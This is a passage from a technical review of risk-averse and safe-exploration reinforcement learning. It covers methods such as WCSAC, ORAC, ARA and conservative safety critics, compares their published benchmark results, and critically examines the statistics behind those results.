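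Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, compare two ways of estimating the CVaR. The simpler critic learns only the mean and variance of the cost and treats the distribution as normal:

CVaR_α(C) ≈ mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) × standard deviation

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 0.05, the multiple of the standard deviation is 2.06. If the guard on the short route is present in 10 per cent of episodes, the mean cost is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 5.4. The formula then underestimates CVaR, giving 14.9 when the correct value is 20. At α = 0.5 it overestimates CVaR, giving 8.1 when the correct value is 5.6.

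The other critic is an implicit quantile network trained on costs, so it averages the highest quantiles instead of the lowest. It can represent a small chance of a large cost. Yang and colleagues report that it controls risk better in complex tasks and when costs don't follow a normal distribution.

Their definition of safety requires the CVaR of the remaining cost to be within the limit at every step, not only at the start. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a state where it will incur a cost of 100, and otherwise incurs none. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the whole episode is 20, which meets a limit of 25. But in that rare state, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 100, which exceeds the limit.

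Discounting adds a further approximation. The critics discount future costs, but the benchmarks add them up undiscounted, so WCSAC has to convert the limit. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 spread evenly over 400 steps has a discounted value of about 2.5. The converted limit will be too strict if costs come mostly early in an episode, and too loose if they come mostly late.

WCSAC also depends on its critic to set the penalty weight λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution early in training, λ stays too low and the agent exceeds the cost limit. An overestimate can make safe routes appear to exceed the limit, which discourages the agent from trying them.

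*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses WCSAC as a baseline for a method called OQ-SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a limit of 25 on CVaR at α = 0.1. WCSAC met the limit in every run on two tasks. OQ-SAC did so on three, and in four of five runs on the fourth. The paper's version of WCSAC used the normal approximation and a fixed multiplier of 5, so the comparison doesn't test the quantile critic or the adjustable multiplier. Most of the results come from only three runs per method.

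### Spectral-risk constraints

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) presents a method that handles several risk-averse limits at once, such as limits on collisions and energy use. Instead of CVaR, the method constrains a combination of each cost's mean and standard deviation. This combination is not a coherent risk measure, because one cost can score higher than another even if it never exceeds it. For example, using the mean plus two standard deviations, a cost that is always 4 scores 4, while a cost that is equally likely to be 0 or 4 scores 6.

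Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for spectral risk measures, the coherent weighted averages of quantiles, which include CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works and adapts it to WCSAC.

The method approximates the weights with a step function, using one threshold for each upward step. CVaR needs only one threshold because its weight is zero up to a quantile and constant above it. Once the threshold b is fixed, the risk is an ordinary average, as in b + (1/α) E[(C − b)+], and an agent can learn averages more reliably than tail quantiles. The agent learns a policy that takes b as an input. A second learner samples b from a distribution and shifts the distribution towards values that earn high reward with little cost above the limit.

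McCarthy and colleagues compared WCSAC's quantile estimate with this linear version on the two Point tasks. They set the limit to 10 and α to 0.5, shortened episodes to 400 steps, and ran each version five times.

| Task | Version of WCSAC | Reward | CVaR of cost at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Quantile | 34.9 ± 0.5 | 14.3 ± 4.2 |
| PointGoal1 | Linear | 33.9 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 1.6 |
| PointButton1 | Quantile | 16.2 ± 4.9 | 25.8 ± 5.7 |
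| PointButton1 | Linear | 14.6 ± 3.5 | 13.0 ± 4.4 |

The linear version cut the tail cost by 37 per cent in PointGoal1 and by half in PointButton1, with a small loss of reward. The quantile version exceeded the limit in both tasks. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a non-linear measure, though a critic that underestimated the tail would produce the same result. The linear version is not always better, however, as it failed to find the right route in the maze described below under any of the conditions they tried.

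### How ORAC explores

McCarthy and colleagues argue that WCSAC explores too cautiously. Their alternative, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), leaves WCSAC's training rules unchanged and alters only the actions the agent takes to collect data. It adapts a 2019 method by Ciosek and colleagues, which is optimistic about reward alone. At each step, ORAC does the following:

1. It gets the mean action and spread from WCSAC's actor.
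2. It calculates an upper bound on future reward. Two critics estimate the reward, and ORAC takes their average plus β_R times the standard deviation between them.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the CVaR of future cost. Several critics estimate each quantile of the cost, and ORAC takes their average minus β_C times the standard deviation between them. It then averages these lowered quantiles over the worst fraction α.
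4. It adjusts the price of cost to max(0, λ − (d − lower bound)), so cost counts for less if the bound is under the limit and for more if it is over.
5. It shifts the mean action in the direction that most increases the upper bound on reward minus the adjusted price times the lower bound on cost.
6. It draws an action around the shifted mean, with the original spread, and stores what happens.

The critics in each group start with different random weights but learn from the same data. Their estimates tend to differ where the agent has little experience, so the spread between them measures epistemic uncertainty. The upper quantiles of cost represent aleatoric uncertainty. ORAC can therefore be optimistic about epistemic uncertainty while staying averse to aleatoric uncertainty. Keramati and colleagues' agent did much the same using visit counts.

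Suppose two cost critics estimate the long route's CVaR as 4 and 10. The average is 7, so WCSAC's actor would treat the route as breaking the limit of 5. The standard deviation is 3, so with β_C = 2 the lower bound is 1, which is 4 below the limit. If λ is 3, the adjusted cost weight is max(0, 3 − 4) = 0, and the agent optimizes only for reward. If the critics estimate the short route's CVaR as 18 and 22, the lower bound is 16, which is 11 above the limit. The adjusted weight rises to 3 + 11 = 14, so a large cost still deters the agent when the critics' estimates are close.

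The adjustment in step 4 subtracts an amount of cost from λ, the penalty per unit of cost, so its effect depends on the units. If the designer measured every cost and the limit in units half as large, λ would need to halve to have the same effect, but the adjustment would double.

The shift in step 5 is

μ_E = μ_T + δ Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

where μ_T is the actor's mean action, Σ holds the variances of its actions, and g is the gradient of the optimistic score. For an action with a single component, the formula moves the mean by δ standard deviations, whatever the size of the gradient. McCarthy and colleagues describe δ as a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. With the formula as printed, however, the divergence is δ²/2, which is 8 at their starting value of δ = 4.

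The critics' disagreement affects the direction of the shift but not its length. Even if they all agreed, ORAC would still move the full distance, towards higher estimated reward or lower estimated cost. The exploration fades because δ falls steadily to zero over training. Like the schedule for Mavrin and colleagues' fading bonus, this schedule can end exploration before the agent has learned enough.

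### The maze test

McCarthy and colleagues first tested ORAC in a version of the Guarded Maze that counts costs separately from rewards. The two routes have the costs used in the example above, and the step penalty and goal reward match the original maze. With a cost limit of 5 and α = 0.05, the agent should take the long path.

The table gives results from ten runs of 500,000 steps each. The risk-neutral baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, is the same kind of agent with a limit on mean cost.

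| Chance of a guard | Short path's mean cost | Agent | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 15% | 4.7 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | 4.7 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | 3.8 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 10% | 3.8 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | 3.8 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

The risk-neutral agent always learned the short path, which is correct for its goal. WCSAC often got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think this was because it overestimated the cost of the long path. Greenberg and colleagues' CVaR agent also ended up avoiding both paths, but because it discarded the many episodes in which it took the long path. WCSAC learns from all its stored experience, so its problem is more likely to be poor estimates or too little data.

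An agent that stays put incurs no cost, so λ falls. The lower λ should eventually lead the agent to try a path again, but in the failed runs this did not happen in time.

With ten runs per method, luck could explain either gap on its own. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large would occur about 9 per cent of the time at the higher guard probability and 7 per cent at the lower one. Pooling both settings reduces this to about 0.6 per cent, so ORAC's advantage in this maze is probably real.

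The evidence that ORAC is faster is weaker. The averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at the higher guard probability, compared with 230,000 for ORAC. At the lower probability, WCSAC needed about 250,000 and ORAC 204,000. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from ORAC failing less often.

In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner and did not explore the long path enough. McCarthy and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 in that corner to encourage agents to explore the path. ORAC was tested with this bonus, so the results don't show how often it would find the long path without it.

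### Results on the Point tasks

For PointGoal1 and PointButton1, McCarthy and colleagues gave both WCSAC and ORAC the linear risk estimate and five cost critics. They trained each agent ten times for 5 million steps, then tested every trained agent in 100 episodes. The limit was again 10, and the number after each agent's name is the α it trained with.

| Task | Agent | Reward | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.25 | Mean cost |
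|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 6.4 | 31.0 ± 6.9 | 15.5 ± 5.1 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 11.9 ± 3.2 | 5.0 ± 1.1 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 12.4 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 0.9 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 3.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 7.2 ± 1.9 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 3.9 ± 1.1 |
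| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 ± 4.7 | 29.4 ± 6.3 | 36.1 ± 8.6 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 16.5 ± 6.0 | 6.7 ± 2.4 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 13.2 ± 5.2 | 5.4 ± 2.1 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 4.7 ± 1.1 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 12.7 ± 4.7 | 4.7 ± 1.8 |

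In PointGoal1, both risk-averse methods, ORAC and WCSAC, cut the tail cost by about two thirds and lost less than a tenth of the reward. In PointButton1, both exceeded the cost limit at α = 0.25, ORAC by slightly more. At α = 0.5, only ORAC's average cost was within the limit.

The spreads of ORAC and WCSAC overlap on every measure. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten runs, no difference between the two methods reaches twice its standard error. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward in PointButton1 at α = 0.25 "significantly higher", but the difference is 1.1 and both spreads are above 3. Individual runs may also have exceeded the limit of 10 even where the average was below it. ORAC averaged 9.6 in PointButton1 with a spread of 3.5, so about 45 per cent of its runs would exceed the limit if the results were normally distributed.

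The learning curves support ORAC somewhat more. ORAC had a higher reward than WCSAC for most of training, and early in PointGoal1 it also had a lower cost. Optimism may therefore help the agent find good policies sooner, even if it makes little difference to the final result.

Its advantage also depends on the number of cost critics. McCarthy and colleagues varied this number in PointButton1, with four runs per setting except at five critics, where the figures come from the main experiment:

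| Cost critics | Reward at α = 0.5: WCSAC / ORAC | CVaR at α = 0.5: WCSAC / ORAC | Reward at α = 0.25: WCSAC / ORAC | CVaR at α = 0.25: WCSAC / ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 / 15.3 | 15.5 / 9.9 | 11.8 / 9.8 | 16.4 / 11.3 |
| 3 | 13.8 / 14.5 | 10.8 / 14.6 | 6.6 / 8.4 | 7.7 / 12.9 |
| 5 | 14.2 / 13.9 | 11.9 / 9.6 | 10.1 / 11.2 | 11.4 / 12.7 |
| 8 | 14.1 / 13.8 | 16.0 / 14.1 | 6.7 / 12.7 | 12.0 / 8.2 |

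With eight critics at α = 0.25, ORAC earned nearly twice WCSAC's reward and stayed within the limit, while WCSAC exceeded it. With three critics, WCSAC had the lower tail cost at both risk levels. The results follow no clear trend as the number of critics grows, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

The amount of optimism mattered too. At α = 0.5, McCarthy and colleagues tried three values each for β_R and β_C, and only the values from the main experiment kept the average CVaR below 10. A designer with a new task would have to search for suitable values, and every trial would incur more costs.

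### Preparing for power cuts

The clearest result in favour of ORAC outside the maze comes from CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent controls a building's temperature and battery for a month, in 720 hourly steps. Its reward is higher when the building draws less power from the grid, and its cost is higher when the temperature strays from the target. Power cuts occur at random and can last for hours, during which the agent has only solar power and whatever it has stored. It can prepare for a cut by charging the battery.

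McCarthy and colleagues set the limit to 720, or an average of 1 degree per step, and α to 0.05. They trained each agent ten times for 3 million steps.

| Agent | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.05 | Share of energy demand unmet during cuts | Share of steps outside the temperature limit during cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 ± 8 | 773 ± 15 | 861 ± 27 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
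| WCSAC | −1,418 ± 119 | 623 ± 39 | 700 ± 39 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| ORAC | −1,299 ± 57 | 630 ± 18 | 703 ± 26 | 0.63 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |

Both risk-averse agents met the limit on average, while the risk-neutral agent exceeded its limit even though that limit applied to the mean cost. ORAC earned 118 more reward than WCSAC at nearly the same cost, a difference of about 2.8 times its standard error. ORAC also kept the temperature within the limit more often during power cuts. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it learned to focus more on the power cuts and less on ordinary hours.

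Caution greatly reduced reward for both methods here. ORAC's negative reward was more than twice the size of the risk-neutral agent's, and its better exploration recovered only about 15 per cent of the reward WCSAC lost through caution. The rest of the loss may be unavoidable under the cost limit, or there may be a better policy that neither agent found. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it searches for such a policy, since it enforces the limit only through the trained actor.

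## Can caution during training reduce losses without costing exploration?

"Safe exploration" can mean that an agent has a safe policy when training ends, or that it suffers few bad outcomes while it learns. Ray and colleagues use the second meaning, arguing that a robot should never injure people while it explores. They expect training to move from simulators to the real world, where mistakes do harm. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

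In a simulator, crashes harm nobody, so only the final policy matters. When a hospital learns insulin doses from real patients, the harm done during training matters too. Keramati and colleagues' optimistic agent had fewer dangerous episodes in their diabetes simulator, but perhaps only because it found a good policy sooner.

### What low CVaR regret promises

Wang and colleagues write that algorithms with low CVaR regret guarantee "safe exploration", and that finding a policy with a high CVaR is an easier task. Low regret limits bad outcomes during learning. In the earlier choice between A (always 4) and B (10, or −20 one time in ten), each try of B adds 9 to the CVaR regret at α = 0.2. If the regret after 10,000 episodes is at most 900, the agent has tried B at most 100 times and should expect no more than about ten losses. An agent that maximises the mean would choose B every time and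 lose about 1,000 times.

A regret bound limits only total regret, which can keep growing with the number of episodes, K. A bound of 9√K, for example, allows about ten losses in 10,000 episodes and 100 in a million. The allowed rate of losses falls, but the bound doesn't rule out a loss in any particular episode.

An agent can also have zero regret and still incur losses, because regret measures how far its CVaR falls short of the best achievable CVaR. If B's chance of a loss were 0.01, its CVaR would be 8.5 and the best policy would always choose B. An agent that followed this policy for 10,000 episodes would have no regret and about 100 losses.

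The guarantee also assumes that the agent can continue after a loss. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which makes sense only if every mistake is recoverable. Low CVaR regret therefore guarantees safe exploration only in a statistical sense, for losses the designer can accept in small numbers.

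### Mild pessimism in Safety Gym

The main evidence that caution can help exploration comes from Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. Their agent learns from every episode but gives more weight to the bad ones. It repeats four steps:

1. It runs 30 complete episodes and ranks them by total reward.
2. For each action, it calculates the advantage, which is how much better the later rewards were than the agent usually gets from that state.
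3. It multiplies the advantages in each episode by a weight that depends on the episode's rank.
4. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the weighted values.

The weights come from a distortion risk measure:

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

Here w(p) is the share of the total weight on the worst fraction p of episodes, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At η = 0 all episodes get equal weight, a positive η is pessimistic, and a negative η is optimistic. At η = 0.5, the worst half of episodes gets 69 per cent of the weight, the worst tenth gets 22 per cent and the best tenth gets 4 per cent. With these weights, B is worth 3.5, just below A's 4.

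Markowitz and colleagues expected pessimism to keep the policy more random. Good episodes mostly contain actions with positive advantages, and learning from them concentrates the policy on those actions. Bad episodes mostly contain actions with negative advantages, and learning from them makes those actions less likely without favoring any particular alternative.

Their robots draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the update to σ is proportional to

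(1/σ) × ((a − μ)²/σ² − 1) × advantage

About 68 per cent of actions fall within one standard deviation of the mean, where the middle factor is negative. For an action half a standard deviation away, it is −0.75. For these actions, a positive advantage makes σ smaller and a negative advantage makes it larger. Extra weight on bad episodes therefore slows the usual decline in σ and can reverse it.

They tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks, which pair the Point and Car robots with the hardest versions of Goal, Button and Push, with five runs per setting. In the tests without a cost limit, each unsafe event reduced the reward by a fixed penalty of 0.025 to 0.075, depending on the task. The table shows results for three tasks, based on 1,000 test episodes per run with the policy's randomness switched off. The optimistic score uses η = −0.5, which gives good episodes more weight.

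| Task | Score | Trained on the mean | Trained at η = −0.5 | Trained at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Mean | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 11.0 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.4 |
| Point, Goal | Optimistic | 18.5 ± 0.3 | 14.0 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 0.5 |
| Car, Button | Mean | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 16.7 ± 0.5 |
| Car, Button | Optimistic | 16.0 ± 0.7 | 13.8 ± 0.9 | 20.7 ± 0.4 |
| Point, Push | Mean | 4.1 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 2.1 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |
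| Point, Push | Optimistic | 6.1 ± 0.8 | 5.2 ± 2.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 |

The pessimistic agent had the highest mean and also beat the optimistic agent on the optimistic score. This could not have happened if each agent had found the best policy for its own goal, so pessimism must have improved the learning process as well as changing the agent's goal. A fourth agent, trained on a psychological model of human attitudes to gains and losses, did about as well as the one trained on the mean.

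The pessimistic agent at η = 0.5 had a higher total reward and a lower cost than standard PPO and TRPO in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, it achieved both at η = 0.25 but not at 0.5. This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism less well than the table does, because Markowitz and colleagues also changed how PPO limits its updates and found that their version consistently worked better.

They then added a limit on the mean cost, set at half the cost of an agent trained without penalties. In all six tasks, the pessimistic agent earned more reward than three other constrained methods at the same cost. A larger η brought the cost down to the limit sooner but eventually reduced the reward, because the agent gave too little weight to good episodes.

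Extra randomness can't be the whole explanation, because one of the constrained methods, FOCOPS, had a more random policy than the pessimistic agent but earned less reward. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that pessimism also keeps the agent working on its weaknesses, since once it fixes one kind of failure, another moves to the bottom of the ranking. An optimistic agent keeps improving what it already does well and neglects the rest.

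### Why extreme pessimism has a different effect

These results seem to conflict with the Guarded Maze result, where an agent that learned only from its worst episodes never reached the target. One difference is how much of each batch contributes to learning. Unequal weights make an average noisier, as if the batch were smaller. With N episodes, the rank weights are roughly equivalent to N × exp(−η²) equally weighted episodes. For a batch of 30, that is 23 episodes at η = 0.5, 11 at η = 1 and 3 at η = 1.5, compared with 1.5 for CVaR at α = 0.05.

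The rank weights also let successful episodes influence training, even when there is a tail barrier. At η = 0.5, the best half of a batch still gets 31 per cent of the weight.

Reward density probably matters too. Safety Gym rewards a robot for each bit of progress towards its goal, so bad episodes rarely have identical returns, unlike those in the maze. Because Markowitz and colleagues judge each action by the rewards that follow it, a useful move in a bad episode can still have a positive advantage. No experiment has yet separated these factors, for example by running the rank-weighted agent in the maze.

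Mild pessimism also gives less protection against rare disasters. If a loss occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, the measure at η = 0.5 multiplies its probability by about 3.4, while CVaR at α = 0.05 multiplies it by 20.

### Raising caution in unfamiliar states

A fixed risk level applies the same caution everywhere. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the agent more cautious where it has less experience. Their method, ARA, uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output. The prediction error u is small in states the agent has often visited and large in unfamiliar ones. Other researchers had used this error as a bonus to attract agents to new states, but ARA uses it to set the level of CVaR:

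α = exp(−u)

The method scales u to average about 1. The agent uses α = 0.90 in a familiar state (u = 0.1), 0.37 in an average state (u = 1), and 0.05 in a very unfamiliar state (u = 3).

Schubert and colleagues trained an agent in a small world with lava and wind, then changed the wind to show that no single α suits all conditions. The best α was 0.5, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the wind. But they ran only 100 episodes per setting. With a light north wind, failure rates ranged from 22 to 33 per cent across about ten values of α, and chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide. The locomotion tests are better evidence that the best α varies with conditions.

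In one of these tests, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground and loses 100 points if it falls. By the end of training, ARA's failure rate was a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of the fixed-α agents'. ARA also had the lowest failure rate throughout training. Its average return was similar to the others', though agents with α fixed at 0.5 or 0.75 did slightly better. Since ARA fell less often without earning a higher return, it probably covered less ground.

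Schubert and colleagues measured these rates every 10,000 training steps, in 50 test episodes separate from training. The results show that each intermediate policy was safer, but they don't include how often the robot fell while collecting its training data.

ARA can also impede exploration. On a simulated four-legged robot with constant friction and mass, some runs learned to walk, while others had a lower α and did much worse. An agent that is cautious because its surroundings are unfamiliar may avoid the experience it needs to learn about them. When friction and mass varied between episodes, however, ARA's final return on the same robot was at least 14 per cent higher than any other agent's.

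*DRL-ORA* (2023) learns which attitude to use during training, as QUOTA does, but treats each distortion measure as an arm of a bandit.

### Rejecting actions that look dangerous

An agent can also keep its ordinary goal and check each action before taking it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. The only safety information the critic needs is a signal that a failure has occurred. Training raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. This makes new behaviour look more dangerous than it probably is, whereas ORAC is optimistic about cost.

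The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if the estimated probability of failure is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the highest failure rate the designer will accept per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If the estimate is too high, the agent draws again. After 100 rejections it takes the action with the lowest estimate. When the recent failure rate is above χ, ε is negative and no probability can meet it, so the agent always falls back on the safest action it has drawn.

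Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. The method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Two of the earlier methods also ended with almost no failures but took longer to reach that level, so most of the benefit came during training rather than in the final policies.

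More caution (a smaller χ) reduced failures but slowed learning. Even at χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times, mostly early in training, because the critic must be trained on some failures before it can predict them. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate fell below the chosen limit. In the car task, giving the agent 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states in advance reduced failures further.

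Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow at most with the square root of the number of training steps, so training four times as long doubles the bound on failures. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the stronger result that the total violation doesn't grow with the length of the run. After an initial estimation period, during which the agent may use unsafe policies, every policy it uses is safe with high probability.

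### Counting the cost of learning

Some recent benchmarks measure harm during training directly. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines cumulative violation as the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit over training, divided by the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy's cost is 75 for the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards. Its cumulative violation is 0.5, even though its final cost is within the limit.

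One study measured constraint violations during training for four constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. P3O, which learned fastest on average, also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O's average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself. All four methods met that limit by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, every method clearly exceeded the limit during training.

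The two methods that adjust a penalty on cost show that faster learning and lower violation don't always conflict. The kind of controller that reduced oscillations in Safety-Gymnasium also reduced violations here, on every task where either method had them. The two methods learned at similar speeds on average, though each was faster on some tasks.

Totals can hide harm if safe periods cancel unsafe ones. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences between cost and limit, then replaces a negative total with zero. A policy that is 10 above the limit for 100 rounds and 10 below it for the next 100 therefore has a total violation of zero. Tomilin and colleagues' measure would count the excess from the first 100 rounds in full. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts individual violations and also reports when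 90 per cent of them had occurred, which shows whether they were concentrated early in training.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy used during learning to stay within a limit on expected cost, but individual episodes can still exceed that limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero permits some violations, and that the limit should be zero where a single violation could destroy a robot or cause an accident.

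### Rare and irreversible losses

The benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring rare disasters. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes. If a disaster occurs once in a thousand episodes, there is an 88 per cent chance that none of the 128 will include one. Schubert and colleagues use sets of 50 episodes, for which the chance is 95 per cent.

They also treat every loss as temporary. A simulated robot that falls or gets trapped starts the next episode undamaged, so its failure ruins at most one episode. A real robot might need repairs, and a patient who dies can't take part in another episode.

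*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut and colleagues, studies irreversible losses using an agent that maximizes the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Suppose an agent's added risk of catastrophe, summed over T rounds, is √T/1,000. The average risk per round shrinks as T grows, as in an ordinary regret guarantee. But the chance of surviving every round is about 90 per cent for 10,000 rounds, 37 per cent for a million, and 0.005 per cent for 100 million. They therefore aim for a total regret that approaches zero as the planned run gets longer.

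An agent that learns only by trial and error generally can't reduce its losses without exploring less. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and prove that in general it must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can approach zero.

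Another way to supply safety knowledge from outside is a filter that blocks dangerous actions. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations during training with a valid filter, and returns at least as high as the unfiltered baselines. An approximate filter that sometimes made mistakes reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

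## What happens when the risk measure also covers the agent's own ignorance?

Keramati and colleagues' agent is averse to losses but optimistic about actions it knows little about. An agent can instead apply CVaR to both chance and its own ignorance, so that a possible bad outcome counts against an action whether it would come from bad luck or a mistaken belief. This agent can still recognize that information is useful, but it may be too cautious to collect it. Researchers have used this kind of model to explain how mice explore an unfamiliar object and why some never seem to lose their fear of it.

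### Beliefs as part of the state

In a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, the state includes the agent's beliefs as well as its situation. The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. Because the agent can predict how each possible observation would change its beliefs, it can plan to learn something now and use it later.

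Suppose A always returns 4 and B returns either 10 or −20, as before, but B's chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. B's mean is then either 10 or −2. These average 4, so an agent that chooses once and maximises the mean has no preference. If it chooses twice, it should try B first. After a loss, it knows that B's chance of a loss is 0.4 and switches to A. After a gain, the probability that the chance is 0.4 falls from 0.5 to 0.375, B's mean rises to 5.5, and the agent takes B again. The expected total is 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 9.2, compared with 8 for taking A twice. The information from the first try is worth 1.2, so the agent explores without needing an optimism bonus.

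### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR has a second definition, called the *dual form*, which shows what happens when the agent is cautious about its beliefs too:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is a factor that multiplies the probability of each outcome, as if an adversary chose it to hurt the agent but could make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. If B has a known 0.1 chance of a loss and α is 0.2, the adversary can multiply that chance by 5. B then returns −20 or 10 with equal probability, and the average of these, −5, is its CVaR.

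Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive process. They prove that the adversary can then change both the agent's prior and the chances within each possible environment, as long as

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α

where δ is the factor for the belief in an environment, and ξ₁ to ξ_H are the factors for the H steps of an episode. In the example with one choice and α = 0.25, the limit is 4. The adversary can double the belief that B is bad, from 0.5 to 1, and double a bad B's chance of a loss, from 0.4 to 0.8. The CVaR is −14.

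An action with a known 0.2 chance of a loss has the same CVaR of −14 as the unfamiliar B, so ignorance makes no difference in a single choice, but it does when the agent chooses repeatedly. If the agent takes an action 100 times and α is 0.5, the CVaR of the total is about 304 for the action with the known chance and −200 for B. Independent losses mostly average out over 100 tries. But if B is bad, it is bad on every try, so the adversary needs to distort only one belief to harm the agent on all 100.

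Information also loses its value when α is 0.5 or below, because the adversary can then make it certain that B is bad, and a bad B is worse on average than A. The agent therefore never tries B, however many choices it has left, even though there is an even chance that B would earn it 6 more each time. At α = 0.6, the adversary can raise the probability that B is bad only to 0.83. Taking B until the first loss is then better than always taking A if the agent has at least 13 choices.

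### Planning against the adversary

Rigter and colleagues turn this idea into a planning algorithm. In a simulated game, the agent picks an action, then the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states, and the algorithm records how much of the adversary's budget remains. Because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length, the algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search. The adversary has infinitely many possible moves, so the algorithm starts with a few and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which to add.

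They tested the algorithm on two tasks and ran 2,000 episodes for each setting, drawing a new environment from the prior each time. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can make six bets without knowing its chance of winning. In a driving task, it chooses a route without knowing how long each type of road takes.

| Task | Agent's goal | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.03 |
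|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Mean | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR at α = 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR at α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Mean | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
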